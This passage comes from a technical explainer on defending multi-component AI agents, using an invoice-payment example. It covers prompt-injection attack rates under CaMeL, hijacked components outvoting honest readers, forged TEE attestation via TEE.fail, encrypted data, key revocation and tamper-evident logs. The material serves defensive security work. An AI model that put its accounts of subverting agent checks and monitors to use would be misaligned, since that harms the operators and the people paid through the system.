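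The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels and keeps the trust labels attached. On a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The flaw was therefore rare in the benchmark, though an attacker who knows about it can deliberately exploit it. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the drop was modest with the strongest models. If a gateway carries the messages, the MAC or signature should cover the labels too, or the gateway could change "untrusted" to "trusted".

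There is little evidence on how such systems hold up against attackers who keep adapting. *guardscope* (2026) reports only one known published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces policies. That test used a single attack template against Progent, which withstood it.

### Several readings of the same invoice

The company can also run three perception components and accept an amount only if at least two of them report it. If each component misreads an invoice with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that two or more are wrong is

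3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p = 1%, this is 0.0298%, or about 1 in 3,400. The risk from accidental errors is lower than this, because two components that misread an invoice will often report different amounts. The harness then has no majority and can ask a person.

These figures no longer apply if all three components run the same model. A smudged digit or a hidden instruction that misleads one will probably mislead the others. Suppose a share s of each component's errors comes from causes that affect all three at once. The chance of a false majority is then roughly

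sp + 3((1 − s)p)².

| Share of errors in common | Chance of a false majority if p = 1% |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.51% |
| All | 1% |

The risk is four times as high if only a tenth of the errors are common to all three readings. If all the errors are common, the company pays for three readings but is no better protected than with one.

Suppose an attacker controls one of the three components. If the other two read the invoice correctly, they outvote it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The hijacked component can then report the same wrong amount and create a majority. The components should therefore send their readings to the harness without seeing each other's.

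To make the three readings independent, the company could use models from two different developers and a conventional text-recognition program, each on its own machine with its own key. This takes more work than running one model three times, and each invoice still needs three readings. The system would still accept a forged invoice, as it would with two components.

### Isolated hardware and attestation

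All these measures fail if someone changes the code of the harness or the payment tool. An administrator of the machine, or an attacker who has taken over its operating system, can normally do this or read the keys from memory. Some processors can prevent both by running a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine so that the rest of the computer can't read it.

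Attestation lets another component check what is running in the protected area. If the payment tool wants to check the harness, the process is as follows:

1. As the protected area starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code and settings loaded into it. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The harness creates a TLS key pair inside the protected area, and the private key never leaves it.
3. The payment tool sends a nonce. The harness requests a report from the hardware and has it include a hash of the nonce and the TLS public key.
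4. The hardware signs the report, which also contains the measurement and the version of its own built-in software, with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
5. The payment tool checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions. It also checks the nonce, and that the public key is the one the harness used in the TLS handshake.

The last check ties the evidence to the connection. Without it, an attacker could run altered code on one machine and forward a genuine report from another.

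Attestation identifies a component's code, and the workload certificates that SPIRE issues give its name, but neither shows that its data is true, so approved code can still pass on a forged invoice. The measurement describes the code as it was at startup, so it normally stays the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in that code. Every software update changes the measurement, so the company has to update its list of approved measurements each time.

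Attestation also assumes that nobody can extract the key that signs the reports. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that an attack called TEE.fail can extract this key. They placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing between them. The equipment cost less than 1,000 dollars. The processor's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys from them.

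The keys that TEE.fail recovered included one that Intel's hardware uses for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can run altered code on an unprotected machine and produce a valid report that shows the approved measurement. TEE.fail works on current DDR5 memory. Battering RAM and WireTap, two attacks announced shortly before it, had broken similar protections on machines with older DDR4 memory.

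All three attacks require physical access to the machine, which Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against. Attestation is therefore still useful against remote attackers and other customers of the same cloud provider, but it is much weaker against whoever owns the machine, such as an unknown company that runs an API router. One extracted key may be enough to forge reports for code on many machines, so the payment tool should also check that a report comes from a machine on a list kept by the company that runs the tool.

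### Withholding data

A component can't leak data that it can't read. The model in the invoice agent doesn't need to read Brandt's account number, so the memory component can encrypt the number with the payment tool's public key, and the model and harness can pass it on unread. The memory component should sign the encrypted number together with Brandt's name, or a hijacked harness could substitute Costa's encrypted number.

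Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, turn this idea into a general system for agents that exchange private data. It has three levels:

- Level 1: agents exchange data without encryption. This is suitable only for public information.
- Level 2: a tool encrypts every item it fetches under that item's access policy. Only someone with the right key can read it, even if the agent fetches the wrong item or sends it to the wrong person.
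- Level 3: an agent also calculates with private data. A program around the agent, the wrapper, encrypts the result so that only people allowed to see all of the inputs can read it.

In one example for level 2, an HR agent tells an assistant agent to send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice, but a mix-up of names leads the assistant to fetch Aaron's instead. The tool encrypts the record for Aaron's manager, so Alice can't read it, though she doesn't get Aron's salary either.

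The rule at level 3 prevents a less obvious leak. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own if Charlie earns over 100,000 and for Bob's otherwise. She may see either salary, but which one she gets would tell her whether Charlie earns over 100,000. Because the result depends on Charlie's salary, the wrapper encrypts it so that Alice can't read it. The rule would also block harmless statistics such as an average, so a company can approve particular calculations with looser rules.

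AgentCrypt uses identity-based encryption, in which any text, such as "HR manager", can serve as a public key. A central service issues the matching private keys, so whoever controls that service can read everything. The system also assumes that every item already has the correct policy. The tool returns an error instead of the data if an item's policy is missing, but an incorrect policy can let unauthorized people read the item.

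In the 914 test scenarios that Karthikeyan and colleagues report, the data always stayed private and the agents gave the right result about 84% of the time. The total seems to count one set of 144 scenarios four times, once for each type of ordinary mistake. The agents were right about 96% of the time on those. On the 338 attack scenarios, their average accuracy works out at only 63%, and on 12 attacks copied from real incidents it was zero. The encryption should guarantee privacy in every case if the policies are right, so the tests mainly show that the software works as designed.

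At level 3, the agent normally sees the unencrypted data while it calculates. For data that even the agent must not see, AgentCrypt offers fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted. For two encrypted amounts,

Decrypt(Add(Encrypt(a), Encrypt(b))) = a + b.

The agent could add up a month's invoices this way without learning any of the amounts. Addition is fairly fast, but comparing numbers takes much longer. In the researchers' tests on a rented server with four virtual processors, sorting 50 encrypted numbers took about 150 seconds, which is too long for a single step in most agents. Sorting the same numbers unencrypted takes a tiny fraction of a second.

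Encrypting messages to withhold data from some components can also make the agent harder to supervise, because a monitor cannot read the messages unless the operator gives it the plaintext.

### Revoking keys

Once the company knows that an attacker has a component's key, it can tell the other components to reject that key. How much the attacker can do before then depends on how quickly the company notices the compromise and how quickly the other components receive the instruction.

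Suppose the attacker has stolen the harness's key, and payments up to 1,000 euros don't need approval. At one payment a minute, the attacker could take 60,000 euros in the hour before the harness's certificate expires. If the payment tool also limits unapproved payments to 10,000 euros a day, the loss stops at 10,000 euros, even if nobody notices the theft until the evening.

Three details can undermine revocation:

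- TLS normally checks a certificate only during the handshake, so a connection that is already open keeps working. The payment tool has to close such connections as well.
- If the attacker still controls the harness's machine, the service that issues certificates will keep giving it new ones until someone tells it to stop.
- Orders signed with the old key may still be waiting in a queue. The company has to cancel them or have someone check each one.

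Agents that use tokens instead of certificates may have no reliable way to limit a compromised component's access. The NSA points out that MCP relies on bearer tokens but doesn't specify how to revoke them, renew them, or control their reuse. MCP recommends expiry dates but doesn't require them.

### Signed logs

After revoking the key, the company has to find out which payments were false, so it needs logs that the attacker can't have changed. Each component can sign an entry for every message it sends or receives, and a separate log server can link the entries in a hash chain like the one for memory records.

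A hijacked harness can leave entries out of its own log or write false ones, but it can't change the payment tool's entries or the bank's statement. An auditor can compare all three. If the payment tool received an order that isn't in the harness's log, either the harness left it out or someone else used the harness's key. The log entry for each payment should also contain the accountant's signed approval and the labels of the data that led to it, so the auditor can see whether the amount came from an invoice or from the agent's memory.

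The NSA reports that MCP leaves the details of auditing to developers, and that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal technical data. It recommends logs that let an investigator follow a sequence of actions across sessions, and software that detects repeated requests and failed permission checks. Complete logs take up storage and need their own encryption and access rules.

A signature alone doesn't show when someone made it. A thief who steals the perception component's key in October can use it to sign an invoice record dated September. To detect this, the log server can send the latest hash of its chain to the company's auditors every night. A genuine September record will be in the chain that leads to one of September's hashes, and the thief can't add a false record there without changing a hash the auditors already have.
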